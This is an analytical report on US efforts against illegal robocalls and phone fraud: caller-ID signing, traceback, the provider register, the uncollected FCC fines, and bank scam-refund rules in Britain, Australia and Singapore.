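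Calls from abroad are a harder problem, because no country can make foreign companies upgrade. Canada and France have adopted STIR/SHAKEN, but China introduced its own standard in 2024. An American company that admits an unsigned foreign call can usually give it only a C. Representative Gary Palmer, who chaired the House Energy and Commerce Committee's 2025 hearing *Stopping Illegal Robocalls and Robotexts*, said there that most illegal robocalls start overseas. He also said that smaller American carriers were late to adopt signing and that robocallers had exploited their old equipment. The FCC still exempts companies that cannot obtain signing credentials, and some small satellite companies. It reviewed both exemptions in December 2024 and judged them narrow enough to keep.

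Some phone companies sign calls they should not. Two days before New Hampshire's Democratic primary in 2024, a man named Steve Kramer sent voters a recorded message in an AI imitation of President Biden's voice, under the caller ID of a local political operative. Lingo Telecom signed the calls at level A, although the number did not belong to its customer. The FCC reached a settlement with Lingo that August, and in November it ruled that a company may hire a contractor to do the technical work of signing but must choose the level itself and use its own certificate, so that it cannot blame the contractor.

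### Following a call back

When the caller ID is false, investigators have to trace the call back one company at a time, because each company knows only which company handed it the call. The Industry Traceback Group, run by the trade association USTelecom, does this work. The FCC chose the group in July 2020 and has kept it since, according to the FCC's *Enforcement Bureau Requests Information on the Status of Private-Led Traceback Efforts* (2026).

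A traceback might begin with someone who uses YouMail, a call-blocking app, and flags a voicemail as a scam. YouMail sends the recording and the call's details to the group, whose staff decide whether the source is credible, the call looks fraudulent or unlawful, and the case is worth their time. If they pursue it, they notify the phone company whose customer received the call. That company looks up which company passed it the call and enters the name on a secure website. Each named company does the same until the group reaches the company where the call started or can trace the call no further. The group can pass the result to the FCC, the FTC, the Justice Department or state attorneys general.

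Agencies used to need a separate subpoena for every company that had carried a call. Since January 2024, each company has had 24 hours to answer a request to trace a call. Bercu, who directs the group, said work that once took months now takes hours or days. He cited an anonymous threat to a rural high school in West Virginia in 2025. The group found the company where the call began within hours, and police established that the caller was not local.

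The FCC reported these results for 2023 and 2024:

| | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Tracebacks of suspected illegal robocalls | 3,737 | 3,606 |
| Tracebacks of live calls | 607 | 1,408 |
| Telephone companies that turned up for the first time | 270 | 275 |
| Share of completed tracebacks after which the originating company warned or dropped the caller | 84% | 69% |

(The 3,737 comes from the FCC's statement that 2024 had 131 fewer.) The group had completed more than 20,000 tracebacks by June 2025. Americans received over 52 billion robocalls in 2024, and the group completed roughly one traceback for every 10 million. This ratio understates what tracebacks accomplish, because many robocalls are lawful reminders and one traceback can expose a campaign of millions of calls.

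The other rows are more worrying. Of the 714 companies that tracebacks identified in 2024, 275 (39%) were new to the group, so suppliers of illegal calls are appearing about as fast as the group can identify them. The share of tracebacks that led to action against the caller also fell by 15 percentage points in a year. The FCC gave no reason for the fall, though the shift towards live calls may explain part of it.

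### Removal from the register

The Robocall Mitigation Database opened in April 2021. Every company that carries calls must file its business details, state whether it signs calls, and describe what it does to keep illegal calls off its network. The database held over 11,000 filings in July 2026, according to the FCC's *Improving the Effectiveness of the Robocall Mitigation Database* (2026).

A telephone company may accept calls directly only from companies on the register. If the FCC removes a company, every company that connects to it must stop taking its calls. The removed company may still have customers and equipment, but it can't directly reach other companies' customers. The rule also affects foreign companies that the FCC could never sue successfully, because they must register before American companies may accept their calls directly.

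In December 2024 the FCC told 2,411 companies to correct their filings or explain why they should stay on the register. That number equals more than a fifth of the filings it held in 2026. The FCC's report on 2024 does not include the number of companies then removed. In a much smaller action in November 2026, the FCC cut off eight companies that had repeatedly ignored traceback requests and gave all other companies two days from 13 November to stop accepting their calls, according to Telecompaper's *FCC blocks eight providers for robocall traceback violations* (2026).

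The FCC can also act against a company that carries illegal calls even if its filing is in order, but this takes longer. The FCC first notifies the company of the suspicious calls. If the company doesn't answer or the calls continue, the FCC issues an initial finding and a last warning, and then a final order that takes effect 30 days later. In April 2024, the FCC notified Veriwave Telco about recorded calls offering help with tax debts. Veriwave did not reply, and the FCC issued its last warning three months after the notice.

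A removed company can come back under another name, as swindlers did after the Postmaster General stopped their mail. Bercu described networks of shell companies whose owners replace each one that is caught. The shells sign up with American carriers using throwaway websites and misleading credentials, and sometimes pose as legitimate telephone companies. The FCC has tried to stop this by naming the people as well as the companies. In May 2024 it published details of "Royal Tiger", a group of people and firms in the United States, Britain, India and the United Arab Emirates whose calls impersonated banks, utilities and government agencies. Carriers can use such notices to recognise the group when it applies under a new name.

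### The car-warranty calls

The best evidence that blocking can work comes from one robocall campaign. For years Americans received a recording that began with lines like "We've been trying to reach you concerning your car's extended warranty". People who followed the prompts reached a "warranty specialist" selling coverage that did not exist. According to Consumer Reports, the FCC received more complaints about warranty calls than about any other kind of unwanted call for two years running.

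The FCC traced more than eight billion vehicle warranty robocalls to an operation led by Roy Cox Jr. and Aaron Michael Jones, with associates abroad and companies called Sumco Panama. The calls entered the American network through small carriers in the United States. RCR Wireless' *FCC cracks down on vehicle warranty robocalls* reports that the operation was still generating millions of calls even though Cox had already agreed not to engage in telemarketing.

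On 7 July 2022 the FCC sent cease-and-desist letters to the eight companies where the auto warranty robocalls started. The same day, in its *Robocall Enforcement Notice to All U.S.-Based Voice Service Providers* (2022), it told all other carriers that they could block those companies' calls. None of the eight replied, and on 21 July the FCC required all American carriers to take steps to stop the operation's calls, according to KRTV's *FCC orders blocking of auto warranty robocalls* (2022). Carriers could comply by dropping the operation as a customer or blocking all its calls. Those that did neither had to investigate and give the FCC a written explanation. Ohio's attorney general was also suing the operation.

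Warranty calls fell quickly. Robokiller (2022), which sells a blocking app, counted 43% fewer in July than in June and a further drop after that. It described these as robocalls in general, but the figure must refer to warranty calls, because the total number of robocalls for the year hardly changed.

The FCC's order doesn't account for the whole decline. YouMail's count, quoted in The National Interest's *Is the Government Winning Its War Against Robocalls?*, shows that warranty calls had once reached nearly 30 million a day and that earlier efforts had already reduced them substantially by June, before the FCC acted. Still, a 43% fall in the month of the order is hard to attribute to chance.

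It is less clear that the relief lasted, because Robokiller published its figures in November 2022, only four months after the order. Blocking also did little to reduce robocalls overall. At 30 million a day, warranty calls would have made up about a fifth of the 50.4 billion robocalls that Americans received in 2021. YouMail expected 48.5 billion for 2022, only 4% fewer, and by 2024 the total was above its 2021 level. Robocalls from other callers seem to have replaced most of the blocked ones.

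Blocking was also easier than usual in this case because one operation was behind billions of calls, its message was widely recognised, and its calls started with eight companies. Blocking would probably do less against a hundred small operations with different messages.

### Have robocalls fallen?

The FCC sorts complaints by the rule that the caller seems to have broken:

| Year | False caller ID | Recorded or autodialled calls and junk faxes | Sales calls to numbers on the Do Not Call Registry |
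|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 53,763 | 38,657 | 92,043 |
| 2021 | 57,075 | 46,189 | 97,677 |
| 2022 | 39,744 | 39,436 | 70,753 |
| 2023 | 31,594 | 31,042 | 57,917 |
| 2024 | 29,180 | 33,137 | 73,028 |

One complaint can appear in more than one column, so adding the columns overstates the number of people who complained. Complaints about false caller ID fell by 49% from 2021, when large carriers had to start signing calls, to 2024. They kept falling in 2024, while complaints in the other two columns rose. This is what we would expect if signing made it harder to show a false number but did not stop people from calling.

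Robocall complaints to the FTC rose by roughly 45%, from about 1.1 million in 2024 to 1.6 million in 2025. These estimates come from multiplying total Do Not Call complaints by the share about robocalls. The total rose in 2025, and the share grew from 52.7% to 61.2%, according to Altwlkany and colleagues.

Estimates of call volume are also discouraging. The US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, put the 2025 average at 2.56 billion robocalls a month, the highest since 2019. Scam and telemarketing calls rose 15.6% from 2024. Nobody counts every call, but complaints to the FTC rose as well.

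Altwlkany and colleagues also measured the problem without relying on complaints. They set up more than 100,000 decoy telephone numbers in many countries and collected 8.7 million call records over nine months. The problem was significantly worse in the United States than elsewhere, even though it was one of the first countries to require signing. Robocallers may simply prefer American victims, so this does not prove that signing is useless.

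### The argument over STIR/SHAKEN

Altwlkany and colleagues conclude that caller ID signing has, "frankly, not been effective". They cite earlier research that found the system cannot fully authenticate calls that start abroad or cross older circuits, and that robocallers have adapted to these gaps. Adei and colleagues agree that it has missed its goals, and blame partial adoption. On this view the gaps are inherent in the system, because a signature is useful only if every company on the route preserves it, and the caller can choose the route.

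The industry says that the TRACED Act worked and that fraud has changed. Bercu told Congress that robocall complaints to the FTC had fallen more than 70% from their 2017 peak of about 4.5 million, and that scam robocalls were about half their March 2021 level. He said fraudsters now make fewer, better-targeted calls, often with a live speaker, stolen personal data and a bank's number on the caller ID, and that this targeted fraud explains the rise in losses.

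The complaint figures supported him when he spoke, but complaints rose in fiscal 2025, leaving them about 65% below their 2017 level. His point about scam calls can be true even though total robocalls are rising, because the total includes telemarketing. The FTC data also fit his account of better-aimed fraud. The median reported loss to a telephone scam in 2025 was $1,835, the highest for any method of contact, compared with $1,000 for text messages. But his account is a weak defence of the system as a whole, because the victim of a well-aimed call has lost as much as the victim of a recorded one, and both calls came over the same network.

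Bercu's best example of progress is fraudsters' use of the SIM box, a device that holds many mobile phone accounts and makes a foreign call centre look like thousands of ordinary American callers. It gets round the checks on VoIP calls, but it costs more and usually needs a person in the United States to run it, "someone we can more easily put in handcuffs". Checks that force fraudsters to use such equipment achieve something even if the calls continue.

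The FCC accepts part of the criticism. Commissioner Olivia Trusty wrote that companies had at times followed the signing rules inconsistently, which undermined trust in verified calls (Trusty (2026), in *Statement of Commissioner Olivia Trusty*). The FCC has responded by tightening the rules and extending them to more companies.

### The rules of 2026

Most of the FCC's proposals in 2026 concern who may join the network and what companies must know about each other:

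- In March it proposed that every company that receives telephone numbers, directly or through another company, should certify that it follows the rules and disclose how it uses them (FCC (2026)). It also took up measures against scams run from foreign call centres.
- In April it asked for comment on what identification a telephone company should demand from its customers, and how often to check it again.
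- In May it proposed that companies should investigate and monitor any company that sends them calls, and stop accepting calls from one that is likely to be a source of illegal traffic.
- In July it proposed changes to the Robocall Mitigation Database to stop bad companies from getting in and removed ones from returning.

The customer checks could matter most. Companies must already know their customers and take "affirmative, effective measures" against illegal calls, but the existing rule does not list the documents to collect. A common minimum would make it harder for a swindler to shop around for the company that asks the fewest questions, though honest small companies would have to spend time and money to meet it. The proposals are not yet binding, and Law360's *49 AGs Give FCC Tips On Strengthening Robocall Database* reports that attorneys general want changes to the July proposal.

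FCC Chairman Brendan Carr has argued that robocallers would find it much harder to operate without telephone numbers (Carr (2026)). In December 2025 the FCC decided that all VoIP companies that can get numbers without going through another carrier, known as "direct access", must follow the same rules. Its new rules on direct access took effect on 19 March 2026 (FCC (2026)).

On 19 November 2026 the FCC voted to bar the three largest Chinese carriers, China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom, from direct access to US phone numbers (Mack, 2026, *FCC bans Chinese firms from direct access to US phone numbers*). VoIP companies that have or want direct access must also provide new national security certifications (Telecompaper, *FCC adopts new robocall rules; allows prisons to jam mobile phones*). China's commerce ministry called the decision "malicious" and said it had no factual basis (The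 Straits Times, 2026, *China slams ‘malicious’ US ban on telecom firms’ phone number access*).

The ban will probably do more for national security than against robocalls. The FCC blames illegal calls on small VoIP companies, which are quick to set up, and it had already barred the three carriers from providing international service to the United States. Losing direct access to numbers would also mainly raise a VoIP company's costs, since it could still get numbers from another carrier. Direct access is much cheaper and makes advanced features easier to offer, according to AsiaOne's *US plans to ban Chinese telecom firms from direct access* (2026). The March proposal would also cover companies that get numbers indirectly, so it could affect robocallers more than the November vote.

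### Who does the enforcing?

Postal inspectors investigated mail fraud themselves, but the FCC relies on the industry for much of the work against robocalls. The Industry Traceback Group finds the source of the calls, and carriers block them. This lets a small staff cover a large network, but it also makes the FCC depend on information from companies that earn money by carrying calls.

The FCC's own enforcement is modest. Its report on 2024 describes sending notices of suspected illegal traffic to five companies and working with the Justice Department on eight matters. Prosecutors matter because, according to Bercu, most of the callers his group identifies are criminals whom fines do not deter. He asked Congress to spend more on prosecution and cooperation with other countries.

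At the 2025 hearing Representative Frank Pallone, a Democrat who co-wrote the TRACED Act, said the Trump administration's attempts to cut staff at the FCC and the FTC were crippling the agencies' efforts to protect consumers. Representative Yvette Clarke said the president's 2026 budget proposed cutting 83 jobs and $42 million from the FTC. Republicans at the hearing pointed instead to stricter penalties and better tools. More rules without more staff could leave the FCC with thousands of filings that nobody checks. The FCC decided in December 2024 to help pay for the work by charging companies a fee when they renew their filings each year.

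## Do the fines get paid?

Robocallers almost never pay the fines the FCC orders. The FTC collects more, because it can take cases to court itself and often sues companies that have money. Even so, by 2019 it had collected only about 8% of the money it had won or requested.

### From a proposed fine to a payment

The FCC has no power to take money from a caller. If the caller refuses to pay, the case has to go through another department and a court. The U.S. Supreme Court's *FCC v. AT&T, Inc* (2026) describes the sequence:

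1. The FCC sends a "notice of apparent liability", which proposes a fine and gives the facts and rules behind it. Since the TRACED Act it no longer has to warn a robocaller first, and it has four years to act on deliberate violations instead of one.
2. The caller may reply in writing.
3. The FCC issues a forfeiture order, which sets the amount and gives the caller 30 days to pay.
4. If the caller does not pay, the FCC can refer the order to the Justice Department.
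5. The Justice Department has five years from the date of the order to sue, and it may choose not to.
6. If it sues, the court considers the whole case afresh, as though the FCC had found nothing. The caller can insist on a jury.
7. If the government wins, the caller owes the money and the government can try to collect it.

Scott Rhodes's case shows how long this can take. In 2018 Rhodes sent thousands of recorded messages from false local numbers, many of them meant to upset particular communities. Hundreds went to people around Brooklyn, Iowa, after the murder of a local woman. The FCC fined him $9,918,000 in January 2021 and referred the case to the Justice Department in March. The department sued that September, and a judge ordered Rhodes to pay in March 2024, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Federal Court Enters $9.9M Penalty and Injunction Against Man*.

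Rhodes appealed, arguing among other things that the fine was excessive. It came to $2,000 for each of 4,959 calls, a fifth of the legal maximum. The Ninth Circuit upheld it in *United States of America v. Scott Rhodes* (2026), eight years after the calls.

The Congressional Research Service's *Combating Robocalls and Robotexts* (2026) says the Justice Department "recovered" the Rhodes penalty in 2024. But the FCC reported that the government collected nothing for robocall or spoofing violations that year, so the department had won a court judgment but had not collected the money.

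### What the FCC has collected

In 2019 the Wall Street Journal used a freedom of information request to find out how much robocallers had paid in fines. The FCC had ordered them to pay $208.4 million since 2015, and the government had collected $6,790, or about $1 for every $30,700, Fox News reported. More than half of the amount ordered was a single $120 million fine against a man who had made as many as 98 million robocalls in three months.

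The later record is no better than the 2019 figure, which might have been low only because the cases were recent. The government collected nothing from January 2022 to November 2023, according to *3 Takeaways from the FCC Robocall Report to Congress*, a critical review by the telecoms trade site Commsrisk. It also collected nothing in 2024, when the FCC issued one forfeiture order for robocalls or spoofing, a $6 million fine against the political consultant Steve Kramer.

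The FCC has referred ten robocall cases to the Justice Department since August 2018. The fines in five of them add up to about $437 million. The largest, just under $300 million, was against the Sumco Panama operation that made the car-warranty calls. That fine comes to less than 4 cents for each of the eight billion or more calls the FCC traced to the operation. The Congressional Research Service reported that the Justice Department had actively pursued two of the first nine referrals.

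It may be too late to collect some of these fines. The FCC fined the telemarketer Kenneth Moser in 2020 but did not refer the case to the Justice Department until March 2023, after more than two of the five years allowed for a lawsuit had passed. The deadline for the two fines from 2018 passed in 2023. The Justice Department pursued two cases, and one of them was Rhodes's, so it probably let at least one of the 2018 fines lapse.

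Prosecutors often cannot find the callers, or decide that other cases matter more. An FCC spokesman told the Journal that many of the callers were individuals or small operations that could not pay in full. Larger ones may not be able to pay either. In January 2024 the Justice Department settled a suit against a company that had helped place billions of illegal robocalls. The settlement included a $10 million penalty, but the government suspended payment because the company could not pay.

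### Why the FTC did better

By 2019 the FTC had collected $121 million of the $1.5 billion it had won or requested since 2004 in robocall and Do Not Call cases. Its collection rate was about 2,500 times the FCC's. The FTC had more time to collect because its count began 11 years earlier, but the gap is far too large for the extra time alone to explain.

Part of the explanation is legal. The FTC can file its own suits in federal court, so a successful case ends in a court order that a defendant cannot safely ignore. The court can also freeze the defendant's assets so that the money doesn't disappear before the case ends. The FTC must usually offer civil penalty cases to the Justice Department first, but it can sue if the department declines, which the FCC cannot do.

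The FTC also sued businesses that could pay. In 2013 Mortgage Investors Corporation, a leading refinancer of veterans' home loans, agreed to pay $7.5 million for calling people on the Do Not Call Registry. The FTC said this was the largest Do Not Call fine it had collected up to that time.

The FTC's cases against robocall operations produced smaller sums relative to the harm. In March 2019 the agency announced settlements that shut down four operations, with judgments of $500,000 to $3.64 million, according to Fortune's *Federal Trade Commission Fines Robocallers Millions of Dollars* (2019). One defendant had supplied software that made more than a billion illegal calls, so even the largest of the four judgments would have cost it less than half a cent per call. The settlements also banned the defendants from robocalling, which may have mattered more than the money.

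By January 2026 the FTC had brought 173 Do Not Call cases and collected nearly $400 million (FTC (2026)). If the agency counted the same way as in 2019, it collected more than twice as much in the last seven years as in the previous fifteen, though a few large cases could account for most of the increase.

For decades, courts let the FTC recover money under section 13(b), which allows a court to issue an injunction. A judge relied on the section to order Scott Tucker, whose payday-loan customers paid far more than the loan terms seemed to say, to pay about $1.27 billion. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court unanimously reversed the award and limited the FTC's use of the section, because an injunction stops future conduct and the section does not mention money.

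The ruling affected telephone fraud cases less, because they usually involve the Telemarketing Sales Rule and section 19 still covers violations of FTC rules. In other cases the agency must first win in its own administrative process, then sue and show that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. A three-year time limit applies. A fraud run through online advertisements may not break any FTC rule, and the operator then has more time to spend or hide the money while the agency completes the longer process.

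### Can an agency fine someone without a jury?

The Seventh Amendment to the US Constitution guarantees a jury in "Suits at common law" over more than $20. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, could not impose penalties for securities fraud in its own hearings. The Court reasoned that civil penalties are a punishment, which courts of law traditionally impose, and that securities fraud closely resembles the older common-law claim of fraud. Justice Sotomayor warned in dissent that the ruling could threaten more than 200 statutes that let agencies impose penalties.

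In 2024 the FCC ordered AT&T to pay about $57 million and Verizon about $47 million for failing to protect data on their customers' locations. Both companies paid, then appealed the orders. The Fifth Circuit sided with AT&T because the FCC had "adjudged guilt, and levied punishment" before any jury could hear the case. The Second Circuit ruled against Verizon because the FCC's order alone could not force it to pay.

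On 4 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 8–1 for the FCC. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that a forfeiture order does not create an obligation to pay. Its only legal effect is that the Justice Department may sue. The FCC cannot seize property to enforce the order, unpaid fines earn no interest, and the FCC may not hold an unpaid order against a company in its other proceedings. The SEC, by contrast, could take money from a person's wages without a jury deciding whether that person had broken the law.

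Justice Thomas agreed with that reading of the law but thought the companies deserved a chance to get their money back. The orders against them had said that payment "shall be made" within 30 days. When they paid, no carrier had ever had a jury trial in one of these collection suits.

The FCC kept its power to issue fines because the fines are not binding. More companies may now refuse to pay and wait to see whether the government sues, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026), though a trial is expensive and can harm a company's reputation. The law firm Morgan Lewis expects the Justice Department's judgment to matter most in large, contested cases (*Supreme Court Decision Elevates DOJ's Role in Future FCC Enforcement Actions*, 2026).

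The ruling probably changes little for robocallers, who were not paying anyway, but it could matter more for the telephone companies that carry their calls. Sean Donelan wrote on a network engineers' mailing list in 2021 (*DOJ files suit to enforce FCC penalty for robocalls*) that the FCC usually withheld licence renewals until a company paid. The Court's opinion bars the FCC from using an unpaid order that way, although the FCC may consider the underlying facts again if the company has a chance to dispute them.

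### Suing the caller yourself

People can also sue callers under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act, for $500 to $1,500 a call, without waiting for an agency to act. To sue over sales calls to a number on the Do Not Call Registry, they must have received more than one call from the same company within 12 months.

One person's $500 would not pay for a lawyer, so lawyers often combine thousands of claims in a class action and take a share of the award. Consumers file more than a thousand federal suits under the act each year. In *Krakauer v. Dish Network*, a jury found that a contractor selling Dish's satellite television service had made more than 51,000 calls to numbers on the registry, and awarded $400 for each call. The judge tripled the award to about $61 million because the violations were wilful, and an appeal court upheld it in 2019. The award was about 9,000 times the FCC's total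 collections from robocallers since 2015.

Because the damages are set per call, they can grow out of proportion to the harm. A jury verdict against ViSalus, a company that sold weight-loss products, led to damages of $925 million for 1.85 million calls. In 2022 an appeal court told the trial judge to consider whether an award that large was constitutional. A careful company can also break the law by accident if it calls a customer who agreed to calls but whose number now belongs to a stranger. Since November 2021 businesses have been able to check numbers against an FCC database of reassigned numbers. Businesses that do so are protected from liability if the database wrongly shows that a number has not been reassigned.

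Private suits seldom reach fraudsters. A lawyer who works for a share of the award needs a defendant with a known name, money, and an address where a court can reach it. Dish had all three. A caller abroad with a false caller ID and a company formed last month probably has none of them, and a judgment against that company would be as hard to collect as an FCC fine. The suits give lawful businesses a strong reason to get people's consent before calling, much as the registry did.

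### Do unpaid fines still deter?

The FCC's spokesman defended its record in 2019 by saying that fines "penalize bad conduct and deter future misconduct". Fines could do both even if they are never collected. An order publicly identifies the caller, which may lead telephone companies to refuse the caller's business, and a caller who owns a house in the United States cannot be sure that the government won't eventually sue to collect. Nobody can count how many people these fines have deterred from starting to robocall.

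The argument is much weaker for people who have little to lose. At the collection rate of 2015 to 2019, even a caller who was certain to receive a $10 million FCC order could expect to pay only $326. A lawyer quoted in Techdirt's *Just $6,790 Of $208 Million In Robocall Fines Have Been Collected* said fines could deter legitimate companies with real assets in the United States, but were less effective against scammers and overseas operators.

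Cases of repeat offending support the lawyer's view. According to Commsrisk, the authorities had prosecuted people behind the Sumco Panama calls for the same conduct a decade earlier. Polynice, an unlicensed radio broadcaster, has received FCC forfeiture orders since 2013 and was still on the air in 2026, according to Radio Ink's *SCOTUS Rules FCC Penalties Require Jury to Collect*. These cases show only that fines failed to stop some people who had already received them, but fines should have the strongest effect on that group.

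Congress could make fines easier to collect. One bill, introduced in March 2025 and still in committee, would let the FCC itself pursue penalties above $25 million when the Justice Department is slow (Modern Action). That would cover the Sumco Panama fine but not the one against Rhodes. An earlier bill would have let the FCC sue over a fine of any size once the department had missed a deadline. The FCC would need more lawyers under either bill, and neither would help if the caller had no money.

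Another Senate bill would collect some of the money in advance. Telephone companies would have to post a $100,000 bond before they could register and carry calls, and would risk losing it if they let illegal traffic through. Insurers backing the bonds would have a reason to check the companies they covered, but small honest companies would find the bond hardest to afford.

The FCC has also begun to fine the companies that carry illegal calls, which are easier to find than the callers. In 2024 Lingo Telecom agreed to pay $1 million, half of what the FCC had proposed. In April 2026 the FCC proposed a $4.5 million fine against Voxbeam Telecommunications for allegedly accepting calls from a foreign company that was not on the FCC's register, according to Roth Jackson's *FCC Proposes $4.5 Million Fine Against Gateway Provider* (2026). A company like Voxbeam can refuse to pay until the Justice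 Department sues, but the FCC can still have other carriers block the company's calls without a jury's approval. In August 2025 the FCC removed almost 1,400 telephone companies from its register without having to collect a fine.

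## What happens when banks and platforms must bear fraud losses?

A fraud can start with a letter, a call or an advertisement, but it always ends with the victim sending money to something the swindler controls. The Post Office intervened at this last step when it refused to pay money orders made out to a swindler. Banks now handle that step, and a law that makes them refund victims works even if nobody finds the swindler.

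### What American banks must refund

The Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 requires American banks to refund "unauthorised" transfers. Regulation E, which implements the act, defines these as transfers that the customer did not initiate, according to American Banker's *Banks point to law enforcement for solutions in combating P2P fraud*. A bank must usually repay the money if a thief steals a customer's password and empties the account, but it owes nothing if the thief persuades the customer to send the money.

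Rust (2026) told a congressional committee in *Statement for the Record* that scam payments by wire, payment app or cryptocurrency count as authorised, so any refund is voluntary. A Democratic bill, the Protecting Consumers from Payments Scams Act, would require refunds for customers tricked into paying and split the cost equally between the sending and receiving banks. A narrower amendment, which the House Rules Committee (2026) published in June, deals with customers tricked into handing over a card or access code that someone else then used.

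### The FBI's freezing team

Without a right to a refund, an American victim's best chance of getting the money back is to stop it before the scammer moves it on. The FBI created its Recovery Asset Team for this purpose in 2018, according to Tom's Hardware's *$21 billion stolen from more than 1 million Americans due to cybercrime* (2026). The victim first asks their own bank to recall the transfer, then files a complaint with IC3 that includes the account details. The team asks the receiving bank to freeze the money.

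Security Point Break (2026) gives the team's overall results for 2025, and the FBI gives the domestic ones. The middle row is the difference between them.

| Transfers in 2025 | Incidents | Attempted theft | Frozen | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within the United States | 3,574 | $833 million | $507 million | 61% |
| Abroad | 326 | about $327 million | about $172 million | about 53% |
| All | 3,900 | $1.16 billion | $679 million | 58% |

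The 72% success rate for 2024 covered only domestic transfers, and the domestic rate fell by 11 percentage points in 2025. The team handled about a third more domestic incidents that year, and some of the extra ones may have been harder to stop.

The team took up about one in 260 of the complaints that IC3 received in 2025, and the money it froze again equaled about 3% of reported losses. The average attempted theft in its cases was nearly $300,000, about 14 times the average loss per complaint. The team probably deals mostly with large transfers that someone noticed quickly, so it would be unlikely to freeze 58% of the money in an ordinary scam.

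### Three ways to divide the loss

Britain, Australia and Singapore have each gone further than the United States, but they make businesses pay under different conditions:

| | Britain | Australia | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | October 2024 | Main duties from 31 March 2027 | December 2024 |
| Losses covered | Domestic bank transfers that a deceived customer approved | Scams that pass through a regulated bank, telephone company or platform | Phishing, where a swindler steals login details and moves the money |
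| Who pays | The sending and receiving banks, half each | A business that failed in its duties | The bank if it failed in its duties, otherwise the telephone company if it failed in its own |
| When the victim pays | If the victim took too little care, or for the part of a loss above £85,000 | If the businesses met their duties, except perhaps for small losses | If the bank and the telephone company both met their duties |

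Britain is the only country that requires banks to refund customers who were tricked into approving a payment, according to Seers of Reuters. The British call this kind of fraud authorised push payment (APP) fraud.

### Britain's refunds

Many large British banks had already promised refunds under a voluntary code. In 2023 its members repaid 68% of their customers' APP losses, while other payment firms repaid 17%. Since 7 October 2024 refunds have been compulsory for individuals, very small businesses and charities. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the Payment Systems Regulator commissioned, describes the main rules:

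- The victim's bank must normally pay within five business days, and it recovers half from the bank that received the money.
- It may keep back up to £100 of each claim.
- It may refuse a customer who, for example, ignored a relevant warning. This exception does not apply if the customer was vulnerable in a way that made it hard to resist the scam.
- The rules leave out international payments, payments to cryptocurrency exchanges, and most transfers between a customer's own accounts.

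The regulator first set the limit at £415,000 per claim and cut it to £85,000 after the industry objected, according to The Paypers' *Lenders reimburse GBP 173 million in APP fraud claims under new regime*. More than 99% of eligible claims fall below the lower limit.

The share of losses that victims get back depends heavily on which losses are counted:

| Who calculated it | Losses counted | Share refunded |
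|---|---|---|
| Payment Systems Regulator | Claims that banks accept as eligible, October 2024 to March 2026 | 88% |
| Frontier Economics | Nearly all confirmed APP fraud over Faster Payments, the main system for instant transfers | 65%, up from 54% before the rules |
| UK Finance, the banks' trade body | All APP fraud in 2025, including business and international payments | 61% |

The Payment Systems Regulator (2026) sets its 88% rate beside the 61% that UK Finance reported for personal accounts in 2024, but warns that the two are not directly comparable. UK Finance's figure for personal accounts rose only to 64% in 2025. The 11-point rise that Frontier Economics reported is the best guide because it uses the same definition before and after.

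Refund rates also still vary by bank, from 21% to 94%, partly because firms record claims differently. Firms that had signed the old code paid back 48% or more, while the rest paid back 45% or less.

### Did British fraud fall?

Frontier Economics collected data from 23 payment firms and counted each scam in the month when the victim paid. It found that the value of APP fraud over Faster Payments was about 21%, or £73 million, lower in the year after the rules began than in 2023. But total APP losses rose 19% in 2025, to £576.4 million, according to UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026). In the first half of 2026 they were £316 million, 22% higher than in the same months of 2025 (Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026)).

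Much of the disagreement is about timing. UK Finance counts a loss when the bank closes the claim, and victims of investment scams may take 18 months on average to report them. Many losses counted in 2025 therefore come from payments made before the rules began. The delay explains less over time, because 18 months before the first half of 2026 is the second half of 2024, when the rules took effect. UK Finance also counts payments that the rules don't cover, and some of those have grown quickly.

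To compare periods fairly, Frontier Economics counted only scams that victims reported within six months, which made up about 80% of the value reported for 2023. It therefore could not measure the effect on long-running investment scams, which tend to involve larger sums.

It is also uncertain how much of the fall came from the refund rules, because they applied to every firm at once and left no comparison group. The best evidence that they helped is that fraud fell most where the new liability was greatest. Before October 2024, a bank that received stolen money generally paid nothing. Afterwards, the five firms that had received the most fraud relative to their size cut their rate by 52% to 94%, while the five that had received the least cut theirs by at most 23%. One firm outside the old code said the prospect of paying refunds had led its chief executive to review its controls. It then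 began holding risky payments and monitoring incoming ones, and its losses were about half what it had forecast.

Some of those firms would probably have improved anyway, because they started with weaker controls and an unusually bad year is often followed by a better one. Banks also extended a service that checks the recipient's name before a payment, though it already covered about 90% of transactions before the study period. But online payments and AI tools may have pushed fraud up, in which case the rules prevented more than the £73 million suggests.

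### Australia: paying for failure

Australia's Scams Prevention Framework makes a business pay when it fails to do enough against scams. The government brought banks, telephone companies and key digital platforms under it in May 2026, and most of their duties begin on 31 March 2027, according to Baker McKenzie's *Australia scams prevention draft code and rules released* (2026). They will have to prevent, detect, report and disrupt scams. A business that does not can face a penalty of up to A$50 million per contravention, and victims can sue for damages (Gilbert + Tobin, 2026).

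A victim may find it hard to prove which company failed, especially if the scam began on a social network and ended at a bank. The government has therefore proposed automatic refunds for verified losses under A$3,000, without a full investigation. Larger claims that the companies do not settle can go to an outside dispute service.

Australia's refund system has no results yet, but reported scam losses had already fallen. The National Anti-Scam Centre, which opened in July 2023 inside the country's consumer regulator, collects scam reports and acts on them with banks, telephone companies and platforms. By its count, reported losses fell from A$3.1 billion in 2022 to A$2.7 billion in 2023 and A$2.0 billion in 2024. Banks had to refund little during that period, and a 2023 review by Australia's financial markets regulator found that the four largest had repaid only 2% to 5% of customers' scam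 losses.

The centre did not cause all of the fall, since losses for 2023 include six months before it opened and some banks began to hold or block transfers to cryptocurrency exchanges that year. But the fall shows that scam losses can drop by a third in two years without compulsory refunds.

### Singapore: police beside the banks

Singapore's loss-sharing rules cover a small part of the country's fraud. They apply to phishing and give banks and telephone companies a few duties each, such as alerting customers to outgoing payments and blocking text messages from unauthorised senders. Victims who knowingly transfer money to a fake investment are not covered, so the rules cannot explain most of the recent fall in losses.

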